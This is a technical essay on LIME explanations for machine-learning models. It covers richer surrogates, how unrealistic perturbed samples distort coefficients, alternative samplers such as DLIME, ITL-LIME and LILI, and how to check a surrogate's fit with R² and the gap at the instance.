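In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) use a tree with soft splits. Their method, NDT-LIME, fits an ordinary decision tree to the weighted perturbed points, then converts it into a small neural network with one layer for the splits and another for the leaves. A smooth curve replaces each yes-or-no split, and further training adjusts the splits and leaf values together to match the model being explained more closely.

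The tests used eight datasets, and the model being explained was always a neural network with four hidden layers. The table shows fidelity, measured as the R² between surrogate and model on perturbed points. For comparison, it includes GLIME, which improves the sampling but keeps a linear surrogate.

| Dataset | LIME, linear | LIME, ordinary tree | NDT-LIME | GLIME, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
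| Breast cancer | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Iris | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Wine | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Digits | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Forest cover | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| California housing | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Diabetes | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Ames housing | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The richer surrogate helps most on California housing. Even an ordinary tree raises R² from 0.30 to 0.89, so the network's output must be far from linear in the sampled region. On Ames housing, the linear surrogate beats both trees. GLIME has the highest fidelity on Ames housing and breast cancer, so better sampling helped more than a more flexible surrogate for those two models.

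The extra flexibility also makes explanations vary more between runs. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured stability as the average cosine similarity between repeated explanations, where 1 means that the coefficients keep the same proportions. Stability fell from 0.98 for the linear surrogate to 0.82 for NDT-LIME on the digits data, but the drop was small on most of the other datasets. They argue that some variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but a user who runs LIME only once can't know whether she got that one.

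They also prove that the gradient of a soft tree changes smoothly with the input. The proof concerns one fixed tree, but NDT-LIME trains a new tree for every instance, so it doesn't guarantee that similar instances get similar explanations. They tested this by comparing each instance's explanation with those of its two nearest neighbours. NDT-LIME did better than the linear surrogate on four datasets and worse on the other four.

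### What a single list of coefficients cannot express

A more accurate surrogate helps the user only if the explanation passes on what it found. HF-LIME's output is again one number per feature. Consider the step at zero, which MARS can approximate closely with two hinges:

5 × max(0, x + 0.1) − 5 × max(0, x − 0.1)

This formula is 0 below −0.1, rises to 1 between −0.1 and 0.1, and stays at 1 above that. Shrestha and colleagues take each hinge's coefficient as its contribution and combine the contributions of hinges that involve the same feature. Here the coefficients are +5 and −5, which add up to 0, or to 10 if their absolute values are used. The surrogate is accurate, but neither total shows that the output drops when x falls below zero.

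Interactions are harder still to fit into a list. In the sign-agreement example, z₁ and z₂ are 1 when a point shares the instance's bin on the first and second feature. Adding their product to the binned surrogate gives

0.56 − 0.22z₁ − 0.22z₂ + 0.89z₁z₂

The formula gives the correct output of 1 at the instance, where the linear surrogate gave 0.62. But each feature's own coefficient has changed from +0.08 to −0.22. Sharing the instance's bin on only one feature lowers the average output from 0.56 to 0.33, and sharing it on both raises the average to 1. A reader can't interpret the −0.22 without the interaction coefficient of 0.89, so showing only the few largest terms could mislead. There would also be many more terms to sort, since ten features form 45 pairs.

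A tree can express the same behaviour as a rule: if both features are positive, the output is 1. This rule is short and exact, and the user can see from it what would change the result. But finding the rule can be difficult. If the perturbed points are spread evenly over the four combinations of signs, splitting on the sign of one feature does not improve the fit, so an ordinary tree, built one split at a time, has no basis for choosing that split first. NDT-LIME starts from a tree built this way. In larger trees, the path to a leaf may also contain too many conditions to read comfortably.

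Both papers claim that their surrogates remain interpretable, but their experiments measure only how closely the surrogates match the models and how consistent the results are. Neither tests whether people can predict the model's behaviour better from the new explanations than from LIME's list.

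## When real data do not look like the perturbed points

LIME's perturbed points can land where real data are absent or very rare, because its sampler uses little information about the training data. In unbinned mode, it uses only each feature's mean and standard deviation, not the shape of the feature's distribution or how the feature relates to others.

Unless the model is linear everywhere, the unbinned coefficients therefore partly describe its outputs for cases that never occur.

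### The shape of a single feature

When incomes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 50, as in the earlier thought experiment, 16% of the points LIME samples without binning have negative incomes. The kernel reduces the weight of these points when explaining predictions for high earners, but not for low earners. In the two-column loan table, they would still receive 16% of the total weight for an applicant who earns 20.

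The harm depends on how the model scores negative incomes. Suppose two models give every real applicant the same score, which rises by 0.5 points per thousand of income. One is a straight-line formula, whose score keeps falling as income drops below zero. The other is a random forest, which gives every negative income the score it learned for the lowest real one. Unbinned LIME returns the average slope over the effective neighbourhood, so for the applicant who earns 20 it returns 0.5 for the formula and about 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.42 for the forest.

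Skew also leaves too few points at the high end. In the exponential data, 1.8% of applicants earn more than 200, or 92 in every 5,000, but only about 7 of every 5,000 points LIME draws are above 200.

Separate clusters cause a bigger mismatch. Suppose a feature has two equal clusters centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its mean is 0 and its overall standard deviation is √(9 + 0.25) ≈ 3.04. When LIME samples from a normal distribution with these values, 38% of its points fall between −1.5 and 1.5, where about 0.1% of the data lie. Another 14% fall below −4.5 or above 4.5, beyond both clusters. Fewer than half fall within 1.5 of a cluster centre, where 99.7% of the data lie.

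The kernel still gives weight to the points in the gap. For an instance at 3 in a one-column table, the effective neighbourhood is centred at 1.92, and the points in the gap have 38% of the weight. In a ten-column table, they have 40%.

When data have heavy tails, LIME makes the opposite error and misses cases that do occur. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a common stand-in for heavy-tailed data such as financial returns. About 0.3% of its values lie more than five standard deviations from the mean, or 16 in every 5,000. If LIME draws 5,000 points from a normal distribution, only about one run in 350 will include a value that extreme. LIME also samples too few points near the mean, because a few extreme values inflate the standard deviation. About 55% of the t-distributed values lie within half a standard deviation of the mean, compared with 38% of the perturbed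 points.

A hypothetical fraud model outputs 1 for payments more than five standard deviations above the average size and 0 for all others. It flags a payment that is six standard deviations above average in size and average on the table's nine other features. LIME gives size a coefficient of about 0.03, even though size is the only reason for the flag. That coefficient comes entirely from the payment itself, which LIME includes among the perturbed points.

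### Features that move together

The perturbed points can look nothing like the data even when every feature is normally distributed. Suppose income and savings are both normal, with a correlation of 0.95. In standardised units, the difference between a real applicant's income and savings has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32. LIME draws the two features independently, so for its points the standard deviation is √2 ≈ 1.41. Half of LIME's points therefore have income and savings more than 0.95 units apart, compared with 0.3% of real applicants.

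The problem gets worse with more columns. If a table has ten features in five such pairs, 97% of LIME's points have at least one pair whose values differ by more than 0.95, compared with 1.3% of real rows.

Strict rules also link some features, so a sampler that draws each feature independently can create a 22-year-old with 30 years of employment, or a borrower whose total debt is smaller than her mortgage.

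Perturbed points that do not look like real data can reverse the sign of a coefficient. Suppose the lender's model adds 1 to an applicant's score for each standard deviation of income or savings. It also adds a bonus of 10 when standardised income exceeds standardised savings by more than 0.95. Only about one real applicant in 750 gets this bonus, so the lender may never notice it, but one in four of LIME's random points gets it.

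For an applicant with equal standardised values, the quirk adds 2.5 to the coefficient for income and subtracts 2.5 from the coefficient for savings. This amount is the size of the jump (10) times the density of the difference at 0.95 (0.25). LIME therefore returns +3.5 for income and −1.5 for savings. More savings appear to lower the score, although they raise it for practically every real applicant.

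The quirk is invented, but training does little to make a model behave sensibly where there is no training data. In discussing altered images, *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) notes that a model can behave unpredictably on unrealistic inputs.

### What quartile bins repair

Binned mode uses more information about each feature because it samples from the quartile bins and stays within the training range. The table compares the two modes on the examples above and on a version of the clusters with 60% of the data in the lower cluster.

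| Real data | Region | Real data there | Unbinned points there | Binned points there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Below zero | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Two equal clusters | The gap | 0.1% | 38% | under 0.01% |
| Clusters of 60% and 40% | The gap | 0.1% | 38% | 16% |
| Heavy tails | Beyond 3 standard deviations | 1.4% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Heavy tails | Beyond 5 standard deviations | 0.3% | almost none | almost none |
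| Correlation of 0.95 | Values more than 0.95 apart | 0.3% | 50% | about 50% |

Binning removes the impossible negative values. It also removes the points from the gap between two equal clusters, because the median falls inside the gap and no bin has to cover both clusters.

When the clusters are unequal, a bin can span both. If 60% of the data are in the lower cluster, the third bin starts in that cluster and ends in the upper one. The training values in this bin average 0.6, which is in the middle of the gap. LIME centres a normal distribution there, and 63% of the points it draws for the bin land where there are hardly any data.

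Binning does not preserve the dependence between income and savings, so all 16 combinations of their bins are equally likely in the perturbed points. In 6 of the 16, the two bins are at least two steps apart, such as top-quartile income with below-median savings. These 6 combinations make up 37.5% of the perturbed points but about 0.3% of real applicants.

The roadmap in LIME's code repository, in the copy on uithub, lists better sampling for tables as a goal. It suggests either drawing each column from the training set, still independently, or using some form of conditional sampling. Drawing real values column by column would correct every error in the table above that involves a single feature, but it would not change the last row, because only conditional sampling accounts for dependence between features.

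Neither mode works well for an instance outside the training range. Suppose the highest income in the lender's data is 130 and a new applicant earns 150 and owes 4. In binned mode she falls under "income > 62", so she gets the same explanation and the same surrogate prediction, 69.5 points, as the applicant who earns 70, although the model gives her 106. Apart from the instance itself, no perturbed point has an income above 130, so drawing more of them won't show what the model does at 150.

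Unbinned mode can draw incomes above 130 but rarely does. For this applicant, the effective neighbourhood is centred on an income of about 97. For an applicant with an income of 200, the random points have a combined weight of less than 0.01, while the instance itself has a weight of 1. The ridge penalty then shrinks the income coefficient to less than a tenth of its proper size.

### Measuring the mismatch

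Comparing one feature at a time would miss the problem in the correlation example, because income and savings each have exactly the right distribution. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole rows. It is the largest difference between two samples in the average value of any function from a large class of smooth functions. For a suitable class, the MMD of two distributions is zero only if they are identical.

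In practice, nobody has to search through the functions. A similarity measure k, which is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones, gives the answer directly:

MMD² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two perturbed points and y and y′ are two real rows. If the samples come from the same distribution, a perturbed point resembles a real row as much as it resembles another perturbed point, and the terms cancel.

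For the income and savings example, with k = exp(−D²/2), the three averages are 0.333, 0.431 and 0.351. The MMD is therefore √(0.333 + 0.431 − 0.703) ≈ 0.25. A standard test at the 5% level rejects the idea that the distributions are equal if the MMD exceeds

√(2/m) × (1 + √(2 ln 20))

where m is the number of points in each sample. This threshold is 0.24 for m = 400, so about 400 perturbed points and 400 real rows would be enough to detect the missing correlation.

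Akhavan Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, applied the test to text and images. They trained a support vector machine classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. For each of 717 test posts, they compared LIME's altered copies with the same number of similar posts from the training data. They then repeated the test on the classifier's outputs for the two groups to see whether its predictions also differed.

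| Points in each sample | Posts where the inputs differed | Posts where the outputs differed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 33% |
| 20 | 100% | 72% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% |

They also explained an image classifier's predictions on ImageNet photographs. Searching the whole training set for similar images would have taken too long, so they compared the altered copies with random images from the predicted class. For every photograph, the test found a difference between the two sets in both inputs and outputs.

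The inputs are almost certain to differ, because LIME's copies of a post contain only words from that post, while similar posts contain other words too. The difference in outputs is more informative, because it means the surrogate learned from predictions unlike those the classifier makes for similar real posts. For the photographs, part of the difference in outputs may come from using random images of the class instead of close neighbours.

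Akhavan Rahnama and Boström report that the divergence grows with the number of points. For images, their MMD rises from 6.56 with 50 points to 65.3 with 500. Dividing by the number of points gives 0.13 in both cases, so the MMD rises because their statistic scales with the number of points, and the mismatch itself is no larger.

The link between this shift and the quality of explanations is weaker. The paper defines fidelity as 1/(|f − g| + 1), where f and g are the outputs of the model and the surrogate. A perfect surrogate scores 1, and for probabilities an error of 0.5 scores 0.67. Fidelity was low for text and lower for images, and the paper concludes that a larger shift went with lower fidelity in some cases. The correlation does not establish that unrealistic points caused the poor fit, because a long post or a cluttered photograph could increase both the shift and the surrogate's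 error. In these experiments LIME deletes words and hides image patches, so they provide no direct evidence about Gaussian sampling for tabular data.

### True to the model or true to the data

Even a large mismatch is not necessarily a mistake. Some researchers want an explanation to be "true to the model", meaning that it describes what the function f computes for any input. Others want it to be "true to the data", describing what f computes for the inputs it receives in practice.

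Suppose the lender's model gives 10 points per standard deviation of income and does not use savings, which have a correlation of 0.95 with income. An applicant is in the top quarter on both. Binned LIME, with its usual independent points, returns about +18 for income and 0 for savings. The same binned surrogate fitted to real applicants, with equal weights, would return about +11 for income and +7 for savings. Savings would get a positive coefficient because high savings suggest that an applicant's income is high even within its bin, which helps to predict the score.

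The +7 describes the lender's applicants, but it would mislead an auditor who asked whether the model uses savings. She can't easily find out from real data. If income and savings always moved together, a model that used only income could give every real applicant the same score as a model that used only savings. To tell them apart, she would have to submit an unusual combination, such as a high income with no savings. The same applies to a regulator who wants to know whether a model uses an applicant's sex or only features correlated with it. Testing the model on unrealistic points is legitimate for these purposes.

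The case for sampling realistic points is strongest when an applicant wants to know how the model treats people like her. LIME's weight of −1.5 for savings in the earlier example came from a quirk that affects one real applicant in 750. If she took the weight as advice and spent her savings, she would lower her score. The weight correctly describes the model over the region LIME sampled, but it doesn't help her because that region includes many applicants who could not exist.

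Some questions fall between these two. An applicant may ask what would happen if she paid off her debt but her income stayed the same. There may be few real applicants with that combination of debt and income, but she could soon be one of them. A sampler that copies past data would give that combination almost no weight.

LIME's default sampling is better suited to the auditor's question because it gives coefficients of about zero to features the model does not use. The other coefficients can describe real cases only if LIME samples different points.

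### Samplers that learn from the data

Many variants of LIME replace or adjust its normal draws. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of these variants, describe several:

- GMM-LIME fits a Gaussian mixture, which is a sum of several normal distributions with different centres and spreads.
- MeLIME offers a choice of generators, including a smoothed version of the training data and a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to produce new rows resembling the real ones.
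- ALIME combines draws from a normal distribution with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each row into a few numbers and then reconstructs it.

A Gaussian mixture with two components would fit the clusters at −3 and 3, because each component could cover one cluster and leave the gap almost empty. If its components allow for correlation, it would also reproduce the link between income and savings. But with ten features, each component needs 10 means and 55 variances and covariances, so five components need more than 300 parameters, which is a lot to estimate from a table of 500 rows. A mixture with too few components would again put points in the gaps between clusters.

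ALIME keeps the artificial points but changes their weights by measuring each point's distance from the instance in an autoencoder's compressed representation. This can reduce the influence of an odd combination of feature values, but only if the autoencoder places it far from the instance. An autoencoder that was not trained on such combinations might not do so.

Realistic points also make it harder to separate the features. When income and savings have a correlation of 0.95, the variance of each coefficient in an ordinary regression on both is larger by a factor of

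1 / (1 − 0.95²) ≈ 10

than it would be for independent features with the same spread and the same scatter around the line. A sample of 5,000 realistic points then separates the effects of income and savings about as well as 490 independent ones. LIME's unrealistic combinations are what normally prevents this loss.

There is little evidence on which sampler is best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for half of the variants they surveyed, and many papers compare their method only with standard LIME.

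### Explaining with real rows

Another way to avoid artificial points is to use real ones. Akhavan Rahnama and Boström suggested sampling from training rows near the instance, and DLIME (deterministic LIME) does something similar. It clusters the training data, finds the cluster closest to the instance, and fits the surrogate to the model's outputs for the rows in that cluster. Every row is real, so all the correlations and strict rules in the data hold.

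The drawback is that a table may have very few rows near the instance. Consider 763 rows with ten independent normal features and an instance that is average on all of them. Only about 17 rows would lie within one standard deviation of it on every feature, and the surrogate's ten slopes and intercept must be estimated from those rows. Correlated features would leave more rows nearby, but would also make it harder to separate the features' effects. Including more distant rows would add data but make the explanation less local.

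Raza, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ITL-LIME*, address this shortage by borrowing rows from a larger, related dataset. One of their models predicts diabetes for patients in the US Virgin Islands, where they had 763 records. They borrowed from 96,738 records of patients on the US mainland. The method works as follows:

1. It divides the mainland records into 15 clusters, each with a real patient at its centre.
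2. It picks the cluster whose central patient is closest to the instance and has the same label, and takes all the records in it.
3. It adds the instance's nearest neighbours from the Virgin Islands.
4. It trains a small neural network, called an encoder, on the combined records and weights each record by its distance from the instance in the encoder's output.
5. It queries the Virgin Islands model for all these records and fits a linear surrogate to the answers.

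Raza and colleagues ran their tests on four small datasets, two on diabetes and two on depression among students in India, with two types of model for each. They explained 40 instances per dataset and measured fidelity partly by AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows averages over the eight combinations of dataset and model, along with the overlap between the top three features in repeated runs. US-LIME, a variant of LIME, still uses artificial points but concentrates them near the instance and the model's decision boundary.

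| Method | Points | Average AUC | Overlap of top three features |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Artificial | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| US-LIME | Artificial, better placed | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| ALIME | Artificial, weighted by an autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| DLIME | Real | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| ITL-LIME | Real, partly borrowed | 0.90 | 1.00 |

DLIME's overlap is perfect because it uses the same rows every time. Its fidelity is no better than US-LIME's and slightly below ALIME's, so in these tests real rows alone had no advantage over artificial points that were better placed or better weighted. AUC depends only on how a surrogate ranks the cases, so a surrogate whose slopes were all half their correct size would get the same AUC as a correct one.

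ITL-LIME's lead depends mainly on the borrowed rows. Raza and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed in four of the eight combinations. The full method's average AUC in those four was 0.91. Replacing the encoder with LIME's usual weights lowered this to 0.86, and removing the borrowed rows lowered it to 0.84.

Those rows are real, but they come from a different population. ITL-LIME requires the two datasets to have the same features and labels but allows the features to be distributed differently. A typical patient on the mainland could be unusual in the Virgin Islands, and the model being explained may never have been trained on anyone like her. The rows therefore have realistic combinations of features but can still be off-distribution for that model. The encoder also trains on artificial copies of rows, in which random features are replaced with values drawn separately from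 each column, but these copies affect only the weights.

Poor settings can cancel ITL-LIME's advantage over plain LIME. For a neural network on one of the student datasets, plain LIME had an F1 score, another measure of agreement with the model, of 0.75. ITL-LIME scored 0.90 with 15 clusters, 0.75 with 25, and 0.71 when it took three local neighbours for every two borrowed rows.

Raza and colleagues also compared the surrogates with the patients' and students' true outcomes, and ITL-LIME did best again. This comparison does not measure explanation quality, because a faithful surrogate should reproduce the model's mistakes. A surrogate that matches the true outcomes better than the others may simply be a better predictor.

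### When realistic replacements backfire

The drawbacks of making perturbations realistic are easy to see in images, because anyone can look at the altered copies. LIME normally fills a hidden patch with its average colour, which leaves an obvious blot. Lindl and colleagues tested a variant called LILI, which uses the neural network LaMa to fill the patch with plausible content, such as more of the background. They compared it with LIME and with LIME-G, an earlier variant that uses an older filling network.

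They measured the realism of the altered copies by their Fréchet inception distance from real photographs. This distance compares the means and covariances of the internal activations that the two sets of images produce in Inception V3, the image classifier they were explaining. A lower distance means the copies are more realistic. They also ran each method ten times on each of 100 images and measured how consistently it ranked the ten most important patches, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement.

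| Method | Distance from real images | Agreement between runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 30.5 | 0.889 | 4.4 |
| LIME-G | 56.5 | 0.723 | about 9 |
| LILI | 6.7 | 0.852 | about 12 |

LILI's copies were by far the most realistic. LIME-G's copies were less realistic than those filled with plain blots of colour, so a learned filling does not always improve realism.

More realism modestly improved the explanations. Lindl and colleagues cropped each image to its highest-weighted patches and checked whether the classifier still recognised it, giving better scores to smaller crops. Lower scores are better, and LILI averaged −1.82 at its best setting, compared with −1.63 for LIME. For both methods, the scores for the middle half of the images spanned more than 1 point, so scores varied much more between images than between methods. In one photograph of a plaster, LILI ranked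 the plaster as the most important patch, but LIME did not with any of eight simple fillings.

LaMa could also restore what had been removed. When it filled a patch that had contained three rose hips, it used a few red pixels left around the edge to recreate the rose hips. The classifier's confidence stayed high, which would suggest that the patch didn't matter. Hiding a slightly larger area solved the problem in this case.

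A conditional sampler for tabular data can cause the same mistake. If it replaces an applicant's income with a realistic value given her savings, and the two have a correlation of 0.95, the new income will vary by only 0.31 of income's usual standard deviation. If the model gives 10 points per standard deviation of income, the score will typically vary by about 3 points, compared with about 10 under LIME's independent draws. A surrogate that records only whether income was replaced would then understate income's importance, because her income can be largely predicted from her savings.

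Plain LIME also ranked the patches more consistently than either variant with learned fillings. Lindl and colleagues suggest this is because LIME always fills a given patch with the same colour, while the content LILI generates there depends on which other patches are hidden. Enlarging the hidden areas also makes neighbouring patches overlap. Both effects create interactions between patches, so the linear surrogate's coefficients depend more on which combinations each run draws.

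## Checking the perturbed points and the fit

A user can check a single LIME explanation by examining the perturbed points and measuring how well the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs. The package doesn't return the points, but it has to send them all to the model. The copy of the code on Hugging Face sends them in one batch, in their original units, with the instance being explained in the first row. A short wrapper around the prediction function can save the points and the outputs, and the user can then recompute the weights from the saved points.

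A bad point with a low weight barely affects the fit, so the useful figure is the bad points' share of the total weight rather than their number.

### Rules that real records obey

The simplest check is to write down rules that every real record must obey and count the perturbed points that break them. For example, incomes can't be negative, a mortgage can't exceed the borrower's total debt, and in most tables nobody has worked more years than have passed since they turned 16. Running the rules on the training data helps to check the rules themselves, since a rule that many real rows break is probably wrong.

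Suppose applicants' ages have a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 12, and their years in work have a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 11. Unbinned LIME draws the two features independently. The quantity (age − 16 − years in work) then has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of √(12² + 11²) ≈ 16.3, so it is negative for 36% of the random points.

This check tests whether independent normal draws produce possible records. It misses combinations that are possible but almost never occur, such as the applicants whose income far exceeded their savings in the earlier bonus example. A high share of impossible points doesn't prove the explanation is wrong, either. When 16% of the sampled incomes were negative, LIME still recovered the slope of the linear formula exactly.

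### Distance to the nearest real record

Perturbed points with rare combinations of feature values may lie far from the training data. To check for this, the user can standardise the features and measure the distance from each perturbed point to the closest training row. The same measurement on real rows held out of the training data gives a baseline. The user can then count the perturbed points whose distance is greater than that of 99% of the held-out rows.

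The check works well for the two clusters at −3 and 3. With 500 rows in each, a new row near a cluster's centre is typically about 0.001 from its closest record, in the feature's own units, while a perturbed point at 0 is about 1.5 away.

This check works less well in wide tables, where real rows are also far apart. With ten independent features and 1,000 rows, a typical row is about 1.9 standard deviations from its closest neighbour. An applicant whose standardised income and savings differ by 0.95 is 0.95/√2 ≈ 0.67 from the line on which they are equal. Adding 0.67 in one direction raises a distance of 1.9 to about 2.0, which is hardly noticeable. The Mahalanobis distance is more sensitive because it takes correlations into account. If income and savings have a correlation of 0.95, the same mismatch amounts to 3 standard deviations.

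### A classifier for real and perturbed rows

A classifier can detect differences between real rows and perturbed points that the user did not specify in advance. The user mixes equal numbers of each, trains the classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and measures its AUC on the rest. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance. Like the maximum mean discrepancy, this method tests all the features together, but the features the classifier relies on also help locate the mismatch.

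For income and savings with a correlation of 0.95, the best possible classifier has an AUC of about 0.88. A logistic regression on the two features would have an AUC of 0.5, because each feature has the right distribution and only the combination is wrong. A random forest can detect the wrong combination if it has enough rows.

An AUC near 0.5 may therefore mean only that the classifier is too weak, and an AUC near 1 may come from a difference that doesn't affect the model. For example, if most applicants have savings of exactly zero, LIME's continuous draws will almost never match them, and a forest can learn to recognise the zeros even though the model may treat savings of 0 and 0.01 identically.

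The comparison should also weight the real rows with the same kernel as the perturbed points, so that it compares the perturbed points that matter for this applicant with the real people near her.

### Why a normality test doesn't help

LIME doesn't need normally distributed training data, so there is no need to run a normality test on each column before using LIME. Such a test can't detect unrealistic combinations of values across columns, and it doesn't measure how the model behaves at the points LIME generates.

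The result also depends heavily on the number of rows. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest difference between the share of the data below a value and the share that a normal distribution predicts. At the 5% level, it rejects normality when that difference exceeds about 1.36/√n. With 50 rows, a feature can be off by 19 percentage points and still pass. With 20,000 rows, the limit is just under 1 percentage point. With that many rows, normally distributed incomes with a standard deviation of 20 thousand would almost always fail if the lender had rounded them to the nearest thousand, even though the rounding barely affects LIME.

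Tests that compare perturbed points with real ones have the same weakness. LIME's points never follow the real distribution exactly, so a test with thousands of points will almost certainly find a significant difference. With 5,000 of each in the test set, even an AUC of 0.512 would be statistically significant. The size of the difference is more informative than the p-value, and its effect on LIME's coefficients matters most.

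The user can measure that effect by removing the suspicious points and refitting the surrogate. In the bonus example, LIME gave income a coefficient of +3.5 and savings a coefficient of −1.5. Without the points whose income and savings differ by more than 0.95, both coefficients become +1, which is correct for nearly every real applicant. Removing equally unrealistic points would not change the coefficients for the lender's original linear formula.

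Refitting is better as a check than as a replacement explanation, because the remaining points have correlated features. If the model is curved, the new surrogate could assign a nonzero weight to a feature the model ignores.

### What the surrogate score can hide

According to LIME's documentation, each explanation comes with two measures of fit, `score` (the surrogate score) and `local_pred` (the surrogate's prediction for the instance). In the Hugging Face copy, these values are kept only for the last class when several are explained together, so it is safer to explain one class at a time.

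The score tests whether the model is close to linear across the effective neighbourhood. It can mislead in both directions, as four invented cases show. All four use unbinned mode, a ten-column table and the default kernel width. The typical error is the weighted root mean squared error, and the gap is the difference between the surrogate's and the model's predictions at the instance.

| Case | Score | Typical error | Gap at the instance |
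|---|---|---|---|
| Income stops counting above 90 | 0.99 | 0.9 points | 4 points |
| Large mismatches between income and savings dominate | 0.91 | 3.7 points | 0 |
| Fraud probability is almost constant | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Only extreme payments trigger the alarm | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

In the income case, the lender adds 0.5 points for each thousand of income up to 90 thousand and nothing beyond that. The applicant earns 100 thousand, so earning more wouldn't help her. LIME still reports +9.6 points per standard deviation of income, with a nearly perfect fit score, because the kernel is so wide that 96% of the weight falls on incomes below 90 thousand, where the line is correct.

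The case with mismatched income and savings has a good score because the surrogate fits combinations of the two that are rare among real applicants. The model adds 1 point per standard deviation of income and of savings, which have a correlation of 0.95 in the real data. When the two differ by more than 0.95 standard deviations, the model also adds 10 times income minus savings. This extra term applies to 47% of the weighted points but only 0.3% of real applicants.

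For an average applicant, LIME gives savings a coefficient of −8.1, although more savings raise nearly everyone's score. The surrogate's typical error on real applicants is 2.8 points. Predicting the average score for everyone would give an error of 2.0 points, so the surrogate's R² on real applicants is about −0.9.

A low score can be harmless when the model's output barely varies. Suppose a fraud model gives every ordinary payment a probability of either 0.010 or 0.012, in a pattern that a linear model can't capture. The surrogate explains only 5% of the variance, but its predictions are within about a tenth of a percentage point of the model's, and it correctly shows that no feature matters much here.

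But a small typical error isn't enough either, because the surrogate can still be wrong about the point being explained. In the earlier example of a payment flagged for its extreme size, the model outputs 0 for nearly all the perturbed points. The surrogate predicts those accurately, yet it predicts about 0.2 for the flagged payment, for which the model outputs 1.

ELI5's *LIME*, the documentation for another Python version of the method, warns that a high score can also be a sign of trouble. The generated data may be too easy and uniform, or the similarity measure may give most points so little weight that the neighbourhood is too small to be interesting. In the original package, however, such a narrow similarity kernel usually lowers the score, because the ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients towards zero.

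### Is there a good cut-off?

Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, recommends always checking the fit and gives an example of how to read it. He trained a gradient boosting model on simulated data with four useful features and eight of pure noise. He then explained a low, a median and a high prediction:

| Prediction explained | Model | Surrogate | Gap | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
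| 10th percentile | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 90th percentile | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Hall calls an R² of 0.72 "adequate", 0.57 probably less than adequate and 0.40 "somewhat poor", but doesn't explain these cutoffs. Ranking the explanations by the gap between the linear fit's prediction and the model's at the instance would give a different order, since the gap is almost as small for the explanation with the lowest R² as for the one with the highest. A noise feature had the largest contribution in the explanation with the lowest R², so its small gap did not show that the explanation was good. Hall notes that the cause could be LIME or the model itself, which may have learned from the noise.

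A cut-off for the fit score that suits one setting can fail in another. A model that is exactly linear in one normally distributed feature and ignores the other nine scores 1 in unbinned mode. In binned mode, it scores about 0.54 for an instance in the top quartile and about 0.04 for one in the third. The third-quartile score is so low because that quartile's average is close to the average of the other bins, so the ones and zeros carry little information about the output. A rule such as "reject anything below 0.5" would mostly sort these instances by their bins.

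Hall also argues that a poor fit "is itself informative", because it often indicates extreme nonlinearity or complex interactions. He considers explanations from such surrogates likely unacceptable and suggests trying a different type of surrogate. This is good advice once the user has ruled out the harmless causes, which are an almost constant output and the loss of detail from binning. The user can usually identify the first by comparing the typical error with the spread of the model's outputs, and the second by running LIME again without binning.

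Recent studies tend to question the score less. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos say a high value indicates a trustworthy representation of the model's local behaviour, but in the income case above, the local slope was completely wrong despite an R² of 0.99.

In *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026) explain neural networks that detect power-system faults and predict buildings' energy use. They average LIME's local R² over the test cases and treat a high average as a sign of a good explanation. But the average can be high even when some explanations fit very badly. If 90 explanations score 1 and 10 score 0.1, the average is 0.91. They also conclude that nearly perfect fidelity and stability make the model "very reliable", but a surrogate can perfectly reproduce a model that predicts badly. Their energy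 model had an R² of only 0.67 against actual energy use.

In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (June 2026), Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene compared surrogates for four classifiers of network attacks. They explained one test case from each of three classes 30 times per configuration, using 5,000 perturbed points each time. With Gaussian sampling, the usual ridge surrogate had an R² of 0.047 for XGBoost, a gradient boosting model. Decision-tree surrogates reached about 1.0 for all four classifiers.

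The R² of 0.047 is a clear warning about the default explanation, but it can't show by itself whether the network was complicated or its output almost constant. The 1.0 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a tree that can keep splitting will eventually give each distinct point its own leaf, so it can score 1 on the points it was fitted to whatever the model does. The study describes no separate test points. Shrestha and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring surrogates on fresh points, though these are also artificial.

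### The gap at the instance

The gap is the absolute difference between the model's output for the instance and `local_pred`. It measures the surrogate's error at the instance being explained. White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, calculated it for a random forest from LIME's tutorial that classifies iris flowers. In about 20% of the explanations, the surrogate's value differed from the forest's probability by more than 0.4, an error large enough that it can put the flower in the wrong class.

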